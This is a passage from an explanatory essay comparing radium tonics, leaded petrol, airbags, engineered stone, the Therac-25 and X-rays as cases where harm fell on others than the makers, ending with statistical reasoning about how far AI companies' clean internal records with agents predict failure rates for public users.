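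Findley John, a doctor in the Midwest, treated hundreds of patients and took radium himself. In 1951, aged 82, he told an Argonne interviewer that he had taken about 1,000 µCi and given his wife about 200 µCi. Argonne's estimates were 711 µCi for him and 508 µCi for her, so either the estimates are poor or John did not know how much his wife had received.

To compare these people, we can combine their intakes of the two forms of radium using the weighting from Rowland and colleagues, who counted each microcurie of mesothorium as 2.5 microcuries of radium-226 because mesothorium is more potent. Bailey's total is then 159 + (2.5 × 140), which is equivalent to 509 microcuries of radium-226.

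| Person | Radium-226 (µCi) | Mesothorium (µCi) | Weighted intake | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Byers, buyer | 349 | 600 | 1,849 | Died at 51 of radium poisoning |
| John, prescriber | 711 | None given | 711 | Alive at 82 |
| Bailey, maker | 159 | 140 | 509 | Died at 64 of bladder cancer |
| Field, prescriber | 92 | None given | 92 | Died at 81 of a brain haemorrhage |
| Seil, company researcher | 73 | None given | 73 | Died at 69 of a bowel disease |

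The lowest intake linked to a bone sarcoma is 100 µCi. Byers had taken in more than 18 times that amount and Bailey about five times, while Seil and Field were just below it. The weighting is based on bone sarcomas, so it is only a rough guide to the jaw disease and anaemia that killed Byers.

John's patients did worse than he did. Argonne located 29 of them and measured 21, most of whom had high radium intakes. Five developed bone sarcomas (24 per cent of those measured, or 17 per cent of those located), and another had a carcinoma in the air cells behind the ear. Researchers found some of these patients because they were ill, so the rate among the hundreds he treated was probably lower.

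A dentist who got radium from John had an estimated intake of 1,180 µCi and died of aplastic anaemia at 79. His wife's intake was 193 µCi, about a sixth of his, and she died of bone cancer at 74. Anyone judging the danger by the dentist alone would have missed the cancer, even though he had the higher intake.

### How the risk rose with the amount

The risk of bone sarcoma climbed much faster than the intake. In 1983, Rowland and colleagues fitted this curve to the records of female dial painters:

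$$I = (C + \beta D^2)\,e^{-\gamma D}$$

Here *I* is the number of new bone sarcomas per person per year, *D* is the weighted intake, and *C* is the rate in people who have taken no extra radium. The constants β and γ come from the data. Because the intake is squared, doubling it roughly quadruples the added risk. The exponential term lowers the rate at very high intakes, perhaps because some people with those intakes died before a tumour could form. Byers died a little over four years after his first bottle, and the quickest bone sarcoma on record took five years to appear.

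Rowland later repeated the analysis with revised intakes, and a model in which risk rose with the square of intake no longer fitted the data. A power of 3.15 did fit. With that power, doubling the intake multiplies the risk by almost nine, before applying the exponential term. A curve with no risk below 79 µCi also fitted, so these data don't show whether small amounts carry a small risk or none.

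With a curve this steep, a moderate user's good health is weak evidence that a heavy user will stay healthy. If a fifth of the radium reached the blood, each bottle of Radithor added about 0.7 to the weighted intake. A buyer who drank one bottle a day would have reached about 21 in a month and 100 after roughly 143 bottles, or nearly five months, which was within the minimum course. A customer who could afford three bottles a day would have passed 100 in seven weeks and gone on to higher totals.

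### Why several healthy promoters proved little

None of the four promoters in the table is known to have had a bone sarcoma. Suppose that each had faced a one-in-five risk. This is close to what the Argonne records show for high intakes: all 64 bone sarcomas among the people measured occurred in the 282 with the highest weighted intakes, a rate of 23 per cent. Each promoter would have had a 0.8 chance of escaping, and the chance that all four escaped would have been

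$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Even if the product gave the disease to one heavy user in five, all four promoters would stay free of it about 41 per cent of the time.

The real four are weaker evidence than that, because Seil and Field took less radium than the smallest amount known to have caused a bone sarcoma and would not have been expected to develop one. If Bailey and John each had a one-in-five risk, both would avoid a sarcoma 64 per cent of the time. They were also men, and men in the files had only about a quarter of the sarcomas expected from the women's curve. If men's risk really is that much lower, both would avoid one about nine times in ten. It would also be wrong to treat the four as typical of people who worked with radium, since the list leaves out Leman and von Sochocky, who had died in the 1920s.

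The makers' experience was even less informative because cancers from radium could take decades to appear. Bone sarcomas appeared 5 to 63 years after first exposure, and the earliest head carcinoma appeared after 19 years. One boy began drinking a daily glass of radium water in 1929, on the instructions of his father, a physician, and doctors diagnosed his head carcinoma in 1981. Radithor was on sale for only five or six years. Even if Bailey had followed every customer for as long as he sold it, he would have seen few of the bone sarcomas it would cause, though he might have seen jaw disease like Byers's.

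Bailey's case suggests that makers may not discover a product's harm even if they use it themselves. He took in five times the lowest amount of radium linked to a bone sarcoma, but had no recorded symptom that would have given him reason to stop. Sharing his customers' exposure gave him a chance of a warning, but one person can easily miss a harm that affects a minority of users years later. His profit margin of roughly 400 per cent also gave him a financial reason to overlook any harm.

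### The buyers nobody traced

The share of Radithor's customers harmed by it is unknown. 400,000 bottles would have supplied about 13,000 people if each took one case of 30, or about 4,400 if each took a three-month course. Argonne's files name just over 80 people who drank it, between 0.6 and 2 per cent of those totals, and list Radithor as the type of exposure for 33 measured people. *Substance of the sun*, a cultural history of radium medicines, estimates that hundreds of thousands of Americans bought radium products in the 1920s.

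Researchers could find dial painters decades later through their employers' payrolls, but there was no such list of people who had bought radium tonics. According to *Malignancy from Radium*, MIT's search for former dial painters also turned up some people who had taken radium as medicine. MIT later advertised on the front page of the New York Times for people who had drunk radium or been injected with it before 1935. In the late 1950s, Time's *Radium Hangovers* reported that Robley Evans's team at MIT had examined 160 people, and that most of the long-term survivors seemed to be in good health.

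One of them was a retired salesman who had traded his guitar for four cases of Radithor at the East Orange plant and drunk three of the cases, about 75 bottles. He still carried seven times the amount of radium that Evans considered safe. By the same calculation as before, his weighted intake would have been a little over 50, so the dose curve would predict his good health. Good health would also be expected among people who answered an advertisement, since only the living could do so. Rowland concluded that the known medical and tonic cases were too few, and too haphazardly found, to give a rate of harm.

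Argonne's list of people whose radium levels nobody measured includes a man who began taking Radithor in 1925. His doctors diagnosed a bone sarcoma in 1943, 12 years after the Federal Trade Commission's order. To connect the sarcoma to Radithor, they would have had to ask him about a tonic he had started drinking 18 years earlier.

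## Five other technologies compared: leaded petrol, airbags, engineered stone, a radiotherapy machine and X-rays

Like radium, leaded petrol, airbags, engineered stone and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hurt workers, customers or bystanders in ways that their makers mostly escaped. These four technologies have little else in common. X-rays are a counterexample, because the people who developed them were among the worst injured. Radium may still have been an unusual case, since few poisons stay in bone for decades and few trades had a habit like pointing brushes with the lips.

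### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in which the fuel ignites too early. By the winter of 1922–23, handling the compound had given Midgley and three laboratory colleagues digestive trouble, low body temperature and low blood pressure, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Midgley was in bed with lead poisoning when a filling station sold the first tank of leaded petrol in February 1923, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

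The workers who manufactured the additive fared much worse. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, describes how they had to open reactor vessels between stages and squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began snatching at imaginary insects and became violent, and five died within days. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at three plants. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, count at least 11.

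Midgley blamed the men's carelessness. Although he had fallen ill himself 20 months earlier, at a press conference that month he poured a clear liquid over his hands, sniffed a bottle of it for a minute and said that brief contact could not have caused such symptoms. He may have been right about brief contact, but the men had breathed concentrated vapour for whole shifts.

He also said that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled leaded petrol for over a year without any reported ill effects. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, argued similarly at a government conference in 1925 that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. But nobody had been looking for them systematically, and doctors already knew that lead could take years to cause harm.

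After the conference, a federal committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. The subjects were all well enough to work, and the study included no small children living beside busy roads. The committee did warn that longer exposure might poison "susceptible individuals" and asked for the research to continue, but the industry funded almost all of it for the next 40 years.

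The committee also had to guess how much lead would reach the street. It relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that the test engine ran for only 1,000 hours, and that an engine would store lead only at first. Independent researchers who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had assumed.

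Much of the later research came from Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. In early studies he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. But the whole plant was contaminated, so the men he called unexposed had been exposed too.

In later experiments, people ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, and sometimes years. The results put the threshold for noticeable symptoms at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) in adults and 60 in children. Industry representatives later argued that anyone below 80 µg/dL was unharmed.

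That reasoning was least safe for children, who eat, drink and breathe more for their weight than adults do, and more often put their hands in their mouths. Lead can also damage a developing brain without causing symptoms a doctor would notice. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had a blood lead level of 16.5 µg/dL. This was about a quarter of the children's threshold, but nearly five times the 3.5 µg/dL at which US guidelines now call for intervention, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The same review cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8 per cent of young children had more than 5 µg/dL.

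Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European chapter, measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead had lower IQs and did worse at school, even after he allowed for social class. Needleman and Gee put the average loss at 5 IQ points, which industry critics dismissed as small. No parent or doctor could detect a loss of that size in one child. Across a population it matters more, as a short calculation shows. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If the mean falls to 95, the shares become

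$$P(\text{IQ}<70)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{70-95}{15}\right)\approx 4.8\%,\qquad P(\text{IQ}>130)=1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{130-95}{15}\right)\approx 1.0\%$$

where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. The number of severely impaired children roughly doubles, and the number of exceptionally able ones falls by more than half.

A correlation between lead and IQ can have other explanations, and a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Official inquiries cleared him, and researchers in other countries obtained similar results. The evidence that the lead in children's blood came largely from petrol is even stronger. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 per cent. By 1996, the average for children had fallen to 3.6 µg/dL.

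Clair Patterson, a geochemist, discovered the wider problem, which neither Midgley's laboratory nor Kehoe's had found. He was trying to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding stray lead in his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Even then, US carmakers switched to unleaded petrol mainly because lead ruined catalytic converters. Every country has since removed lead from petrol for cars, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

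Midgley and the children differed most in how long they were exposed to lead and how susceptible they were to it. His poisoning confirmed that a large dose makes an adult ill within months, which doctors had known for centuries, but it did not show him how a small daily dose would affect a two-year-old.

### Airbags

Airbag engineers encountered the hazard mostly in crash tests, where they used dummies because they could not put a child in front of an inflating bag. The standard dummy in US frontal tests represented an average-sized man, about 5 feet 9 inches tall. In 1983 only 14 per cent of American drivers wore seat belts, so the rules required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour. To stop an unbelted adult in time, the bag had to inflate very fast and with great force.

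That force killed people who were too close to it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) confirmed the first death of a driver in 1991 and of a child in 1993. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths by the start of that year: 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. They died in minor or moderate crashes, in which the car's speed changed by less than 25 miles per hour. Most would probably have lived if the airbag had not inflated.

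Kindelberger, Chidester and Ferguson report in *Air Bag Crash Investigations* that by January 2003 passenger airbags had killed 114 children who were not in rear-facing seats. Of these, 64 wore no restraint and 21 were on somebody's lap. In 95 of the 114 cases the driver had braked before the impact, and the braking threw the child towards the dashboard just before the airbag inflated.

Seat belts did not protect everyone from airbags. Of the 25 drivers who died while using a belt, properly or not, 19 were 5 feet 4 inches or shorter, and short drivers sit close to the wheel to reach the pedals. Ten of the 26 infants who died were in suitable seats strapped in with the car's belt, but in the front, where a rear-facing seat puts the baby's head next to the airbag.

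So the victims were smaller than the test dummy and sat closer to the airbag. Infants and young children also did not choose where they sat. An airbag engineer of average height could have driven a car with airbags for years at little risk from them.

Ignorance explains only part of the children's deaths, because the danger from airbags was on record before most of them happened. General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, and two people in them died because they were out of position when the bag inflated. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* also lists a warning the agency gave parents in 1991 about child seats in cars with airbags, two years before it confirmed a child's death. The required tests did not cover the danger.

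Overall figures also made it easy to underestimate the danger to children. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives by November 1996. By then its investigators had found 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child, or one for every 54 people saved. But 1,500 of those saved were drivers. Only 164 were passengers, about five for each child killed, and many of them were presumably adults. One estimate from the period was that airbags raised the risk of death for children under ten by about 21 per cent.

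Routine monitoring can be slow to detect harms as rare as airbag deaths. NHTSA already ran a national random sample of crashes, from which it could estimate how often a given injury occurred, but Kindelberger and colleagues report that the sample included no airbag deaths until 1997, six years after the first confirmed one. Special investigators found the deaths by following up individual reports and, from 1992, by searching the national register of fatal crashes for suspicious cases.

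In 1996 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began a campaign to move children to the back seat. The share of parents who thought the front seat was safe for a child of eight or under, in a car with a passenger airbag, fell from 78 per cent that year to 18 per cent in 2002. In March 1997 the agency also let manufacturers fit less forceful bags by allowing a gentler test. They could jerk the car backwards on a sled to imitate a crash at 25 miles per hour, instead of making it hit something.

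Both measures seem to have worked for children. Child deaths per registered vehicle fell from year to year even in cars with the old bags, which suggests that parents had changed their habits. In any given year, the rate was also lower in cars with the new bags. Among children in the front seat, the new bags cut airbag deaths in low-speed crashes by 83 per cent. For drivers, the advice to sit at least 10 inches from the wheel appears to have mattered more than the redesign.

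The sled test still did not check what happened to somebody leaning against the dashboard. In 2000 NHTSA adopted another rule, which added dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six, and required tests with some of them right up against the airbag. Carmakers could pass the child tests by making the bag inflate more gently or by using sensors that switched it off. NHTSA confirmed two airbag deaths in 2007 and one in 2008.

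### Engineered stone

Engineered stone, often sold as "quartz", is a popular material for kitchen worktops. Manufacturers bind finely crushed quartz into slabs with resin and pigment. The slabs are usually more than 90 per cent crystalline silica. Cutting, grinding or polishing them releases silica dust fine enough to reach the deepest parts of a worker's lungs, where it causes silicosis, an incurable scarring. Buyers are not at risk, because a finished slab sheds no dust in ordinary use.

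Doctors published the first cases of silicosis in engineered stone workers in 2010, about three decades after the product came on the market. *Silicosis among Workers Fabricating Engineered Stone (“Quartz”) Countertops in California* (Heinzerling, Flattery and colleagues, 2026) reports 592 cases in the state between January 2019 and June 2026. All but one of the patients were men, and 98 per cent were Latino. Among those whose age was known, half were 46 or younger at diagnosis.

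Earlier notices from the California Department of Public Health, including *Silicosis Cases in Countertop Workers Continue to Rise* (2025), show how quickly the number of cases has grown.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Lung transplants | Deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 March 2025 | 259 | 30 | 15 |
| 13 November 2025 | 432 | 48 | 25 |
| June 2026 | 592 | 65 | 31 |

The number of recorded silicosis cases more than doubled in 15 months. Some of the increase must be older illness that had gone uncounted, because California began requiring doctors to report the disease in June 2025.

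The state's first known patient was a countertop worker who was diagnosed at 32 and died at 38. Health officials went to his employer and found two more cases among former workers, one of whom had already died. They then screened the company's 43 current employees and found five more. Screening only the current staff would have missed the people who had become too ill to keep working there, a form of what epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect.

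Queensland, Australia, offered screening to all its current and former countertop workers, and more than a quarter of them had silicosis. California has thousands of such workers. If the Queensland rate applied to even 4,000 of them, about 1,000 would have the disease. California's rate could be higher or lower, since workers in the two places may differ in how long they have done the work and how often they cut stone without water.

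Protection from dust is probably the main difference between workers who make slabs and workers who cut them. Water-fed tools and ventilation keep much of the dust out of the air, but Heinzerling and colleagues note that they are expensive to install and maintain, and that workers can be overexposed even with the recommended equipment. A small shop often can't spread the cost over a huge output as a large slab factory can, and it has little reason to expect an inspection. In 2024 California's workplace safety agency inspected 85 of more than 1,300 shops and found violations in 95 per cent of those inspected.

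The Californian figures are good evidence that people who cut and finish worktops suffered terribly, but they cover only those workers. Slab factories grind quartz to powder, so their workers face the same hazard, and without a matching count of their illnesses we can't tell whether they fared much better than the cutters. The slab companies' inventors and managers are a more reliable comparison, because their jobs don't require them to stand over a saw.

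Australia banned the manufacture, import and cutting of engineered stone in 2024. California first tightened its dust rules with an emergency regulation in 2023, which became permanent in early 2025. In May 2026 the state's safety standards board told its enforcement agency to begin emergency rulemaking to ban cutting or installing engineered stone with more than 1 per cent crystalline silica. Since the Australian ban, manufacturers have begun offering worktops made with amorphous silica, a non-crystalline form that is much less likely to cause silicosis.

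### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and installed in 11 hospitals. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

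The machine could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment through a target and a filter, which weakened it and spread it out. These parts sat on a turntable, which moved them out of the way for electron treatment. The great danger was therefore that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL's earlier machines had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software, much of it adapted from those machines.

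AECL's engineers worked with the machine at its console, as testers. A 1983 company safety analysis gave them reason to feel confident. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, but did not explain the figure. The analysis assumed that testing had already removed most programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the calculation.

On 21 March 1986 a man received a radiation overdose during his ninth treatment at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The centre had used its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine on more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. The operator was experienced and typed fast.

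1. She typed "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients, when this one needed "e" for electrons. She filled in the other fields and reached the bottom of the screen, and the program recorded that she had finished.
2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds the program should have kept checking for changes to the prescription. Because of a coding error, it stopped checking after the first magnet.
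4. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and tapped the return key until she was back at the bottom, all within the eight seconds. The screen showed the correction. A separate part of the program read it too, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The beam settings were still the ones for X-rays. No part of the program compared them with the position of the turntable, so the screen announced that the beam was ready, and she switched it on.

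The man should have received 180 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. Later simulations suggest he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He felt as if somebody had poured hot coffee on his back.

The operator's console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far too low. Because the machine often stopped for trivial reasons, operators were used to pressing "P" to proceed, and she did. The patient was getting up to find help when a second shock hit his arm. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day. He died five months later.

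Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Staff in Tyler started using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced the error and found that it depended on typing speed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When an AECL engineer rang the next day and said he still couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster, and the error then appeared on the company's own machine too.

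AECL's engineers knew far more about the Therac-25 than the operator did, but they did not enter prescriptions all day. The relevant difference here is route, because the hazard could reach a patient only through a particular sequence of keystrokes at a particular pace. AECL had made that pace possible by letting operators copy values with the return key, after early operators complained that data entry was slow. Patients had the least power to stop an exposure because they lay alone in a shielded room.

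Beginners could trigger the fault too. The older Therac-20 contained the same fault, and the University of Chicago used one for teaching. The physicist there had noticed that whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, and then ran well for months. Beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in odd ways, and some of those sequences set off the fault. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 still had protective circuits that cut off the beam. Both practised operators and beginners used the software in ways its makers had not tested.

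Fast typing explains only the two Tyler accidents. A different error caused the accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, when a patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The program ran a safety check on the turntable only when a counter was above zero, and it added one to the counter on each pass through a routine. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator in Yakima happened to press a button at that moment.

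A fault like that has nothing to do with skill. If each press had a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the wrong moment, somebody who tried it 100 times would never see the fault with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{100}\approx 0.68$$

A careful tester could easily have missed the fault, but hospitals treating patients every day were likely to run into it eventually. No one ever confirmed what caused the other three accidents, in Georgia, Ontario and Yakima in 1985, although the one in Ontario closely resembled the second at Yakima.

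Hospitals might have found the pattern sooner if they had known about one another's accidents. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Ontario overdose the previous summer. Tyler's physicist said AECL had told him the same. Users of the machine later formed a group, which reviewed all six accidents with AECL and the regulators at a meeting in March 1987. AECL eventually added hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls such backups where they still exist.

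### X-rays

The makers of X-ray equipment were badly hurt themselves. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in November 1895, and within months experimenters were building their own tubes. The simplest way to test a tube was to put a hand in front of it and look at the bones on a screen. Clarence Dally, who worked for Thomas Edison, did this constantly. He developed burns and then cancer, and surgeons amputated parts of both his arms. Edison gave up working on X-rays, and Dally died in 1904, aged 39.

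Others had identified the danger much earlier. In 1896 the engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one of his little fingers to an X-ray tube and published a description of the burn. A memorial in Hamburg to people who had died from working with X-rays and radium carried 169 names when it opened in 1936. Many of them were doctors and technicians who had invented nothing. The list leaves out people who did the same work unharmed, so we can't calculate a rate from it. Some early patients also had burns and lost hair, but they might be exposed only a few times in their lives, while experimenters were exposed every day.

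X-rays differ from the other cases in two ways. The pioneers were exposed in the same way as their patients, but much more heavily, so almost any harm that a patient could suffer was likely to happen to them first. The early injuries also appeared within days or weeks, on the hand that had been in the beam, so the cause was easy to guess. The makers of radium tonics shared only the first of these features, because the cancers radium caused appeared too late to serve as a warning.

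Even the X-ray pioneers could warn only about injuries like their own. From the 1920s, many shoe shops used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes. The pioneers' burnt hands were poor evidence of what small, repeated doses would do to children's growing feet, or to the shop assistants who stood beside the machines all week.

### The trouble with choosing cases by hand

Four of these cases are included because they were already known as disasters in which the harm fell on people other than the maker. They prove that this can happen in very different industries, but they can't show how often it does. If 1,000 harmful technologies had come into use in the past century, a historian could find four cases like these whether the makers had largely escaped the harm in 50 of them or in 900.

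The bias could run in either direction. When a chemist burns a hand and abandons a compound, there are no victims, lawsuits or books, so people easily forget cases in which the makers' own injuries gave a useful warning. That makes the pattern look more common than it is. Histories also omit harms to scattered customers whom nobody traces, such as most buyers of radium tonics, which makes the pattern look less common.

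It is also suspiciously easy to explain a case afterwards by one of the five differences in exposure, because almost any two groups of people differ in at least one. The children killed by airbags differed from the engineers in nearly all five. A fairer test would start with a fixed list, such as every product a regulator recalled in a given year. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would use the exposure patterns to predict who was hurt first, then check their predictions.

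The evidence within each case is stronger than the evidence from comparing the cases. Hager could reproduce the Tyler overdose whenever he typed fast enough, and children's blood lead fell as lead was removed from petrol. These findings establish what caused particular harms, regardless of what happened in other industries, but those causes may not be typical. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents have not involved coding errors like those in the Therac-25. More often, the software's requirements left out a situation that later arose.

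## What a clean safety record among insiders can and cannot show

The cancer centre in Tyler had used its Therac-25 on more than 500 patients before the first overdose there. A record like that is evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how strong the evidence is if future use resembles past use. But the public's use of AI agents may not resemble use by an AI company's staff, who may give agents different work and catch more of their mistakes.

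### The rule of three

Suppose a machine harms each patient with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* patients in a row escape harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate of harm that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

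If a machine has treated n patients without an accident, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accident rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 500 patients the limit is 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 167. A machine that harmed patients at that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of treating 500 of them without an accident.

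Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three when keyhole surgery was booming and some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule is a good approximation for more than about 30 trials, but the exact formula is better for fewer. William Bailey, who probably drank his own radium tonic, counts as one trial, for which the exact upper limit on the risk is 95 per cent.

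The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. Working out how likely each possible rate is requires some belief about the rate from before the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting results. After 100 clean trials, for example, two standard choices give 95 per cent limits of 2.9 and 1.9 per cent. They recommend using whatever is already known, such as how often similar machines have failed.

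Engineers apply the same reasoning to software. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99 per cent confidence in that target requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about 46,000. The tests must be independent and follow the pattern of demands that the system meets in service, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls an operational profile.

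Agents can easily violate the independence condition. Suppose 100 employees each have an agent do a different routine job 1,000 times, and each job either always works or always fails. The company then has 100,000 clean runs but only 100 independent trials, so the upper limit is 3 per cent, not 0.003 per cent.

### How the mix of uses changes the failure rate

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Weighting the cat and dog results from either test by those real proportions would give the same figure.

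The same sum works for any group of users. If *s* is the share of a group's tasks that are of a certain kind, and *r* is the failure rate on that kind of task, the group's overall failure rate is

$$R = s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + s_3 r_3 + \dots$$

The figures in this example are invented. An agent does three kinds of work, and its failure rate on each is the same for every user.

| Kind of work | Failure rate | Share of insiders' tasks | Share of public's tasks | Insider failures per 100,000 tasks | Public failures per 100,000 tasks |
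|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 20% | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Benefit claims | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 0 | 30.0 |
| All work | | | | 1.09 | 35.2 |

The public's failure rate is about 32 times the insiders', although nobody in either group is more careless or unlucky than anyone else.

If the insiders did 100,000 tasks, they would have about a one in three chance of seeing no failures. If they saw none, the rule of three would put their failure rate below 3 in 100,000. That limit is correct for the insiders, but the public's real rate is nearly 12 times higher.

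*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups in drug trials. Applying it to each type of task in the insiders' record shows where there is little evidence. The 99,000 clean coding tasks still give a limit of about 3 in 100,000, but the 1,000 spreadsheet tasks give a limit of 3 in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher. The record includes no benefit claims, so the rule gives no limit for them.

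### Overlap

Suppose the company learns what share of the public's tasks falls into each category and reweights its own record to match, as the testers could with cats and dogs. With enough data, it would find that coding and spreadsheets contribute 5.2 failures per 100,000 public tasks. Benefit claims make up 30% of public tasks, but their failure rate is unknown. The insiders' data therefore can't narrow the public's total beyond a range from 5.2, if benefit claims never fail, to about 30,005, if they always do.

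Reweighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of use in one group must also occur in the group whose record stands in for it. Statisticians usually call this condition positivity. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the people to whom a medical study's results might apply into those the study represents well, underrepresents or does not represent at all. In the invented example, coding is well represented, spreadsheets are underrepresented and benefit claims are unrepresented.

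Spreadsheet tasks make up 1 per cent of the insiders' work and 50 per cent of the public's. Each insider spreadsheet task therefore has to count 50 times when estimating the public's failure rate, so a single chance failure can change the estimate a lot. Ten times as many tasks would make it much steadier. But no amount of data on coding would improve the estimate for benefit claims.

Dropping the missing group and rescaling the rest can greatly underestimate the public failure rate. In the example, this method gives a rate of 7.4 per 100,000, which might look cautious because it is nearly seven times the insiders' rate, but the true public rate is almost five times that estimate.

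The difference between too little use and the wrong kind of use also matters when forecasting rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a small set of prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to estimate the worst that a much larger set would contain. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they drew both sets from the same source. Their method could therefore help a company predict which failures a hundred times more coding would reveal, but not which would appear in work on benefit claims.

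Even within the same category, tasks may differ between groups. An engineer's spreadsheet request, for example, may be clearer than a shopkeeper's. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the categories until every case within one probably has the same failure rate, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Researchers who apply medical trial results to new patients make a similar assumption about people with the same recorded characteristics. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) points out that nobody can test this assumption from the data, and recommends checking how much the conclusions would change if it were wrong.

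If companies published what their staff do with agents, outsiders could at least look for missing categories of use. Under the reporting template from Delaney and colleagues, companies would describe the activities for which they used internal models, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing data. A company could also test agents on a missing use, but only if somebody thought of it. For example, if agents fail on one benefit claim in 1,000, testing them on 3,000 realistic claims would reveal at least one failure 95 per cent of the time.

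### Errors that experts catch

The example so far treats every failure as equally harmful, but a user who notices an error in time may suffer no harm. Suppose experts catch 95 per cent of an agent's errors and novices catch 20 per cent. Experts then miss 5 per cent and novices miss 80 per cent, so at the same error rate novices suffer 16 times the harm.

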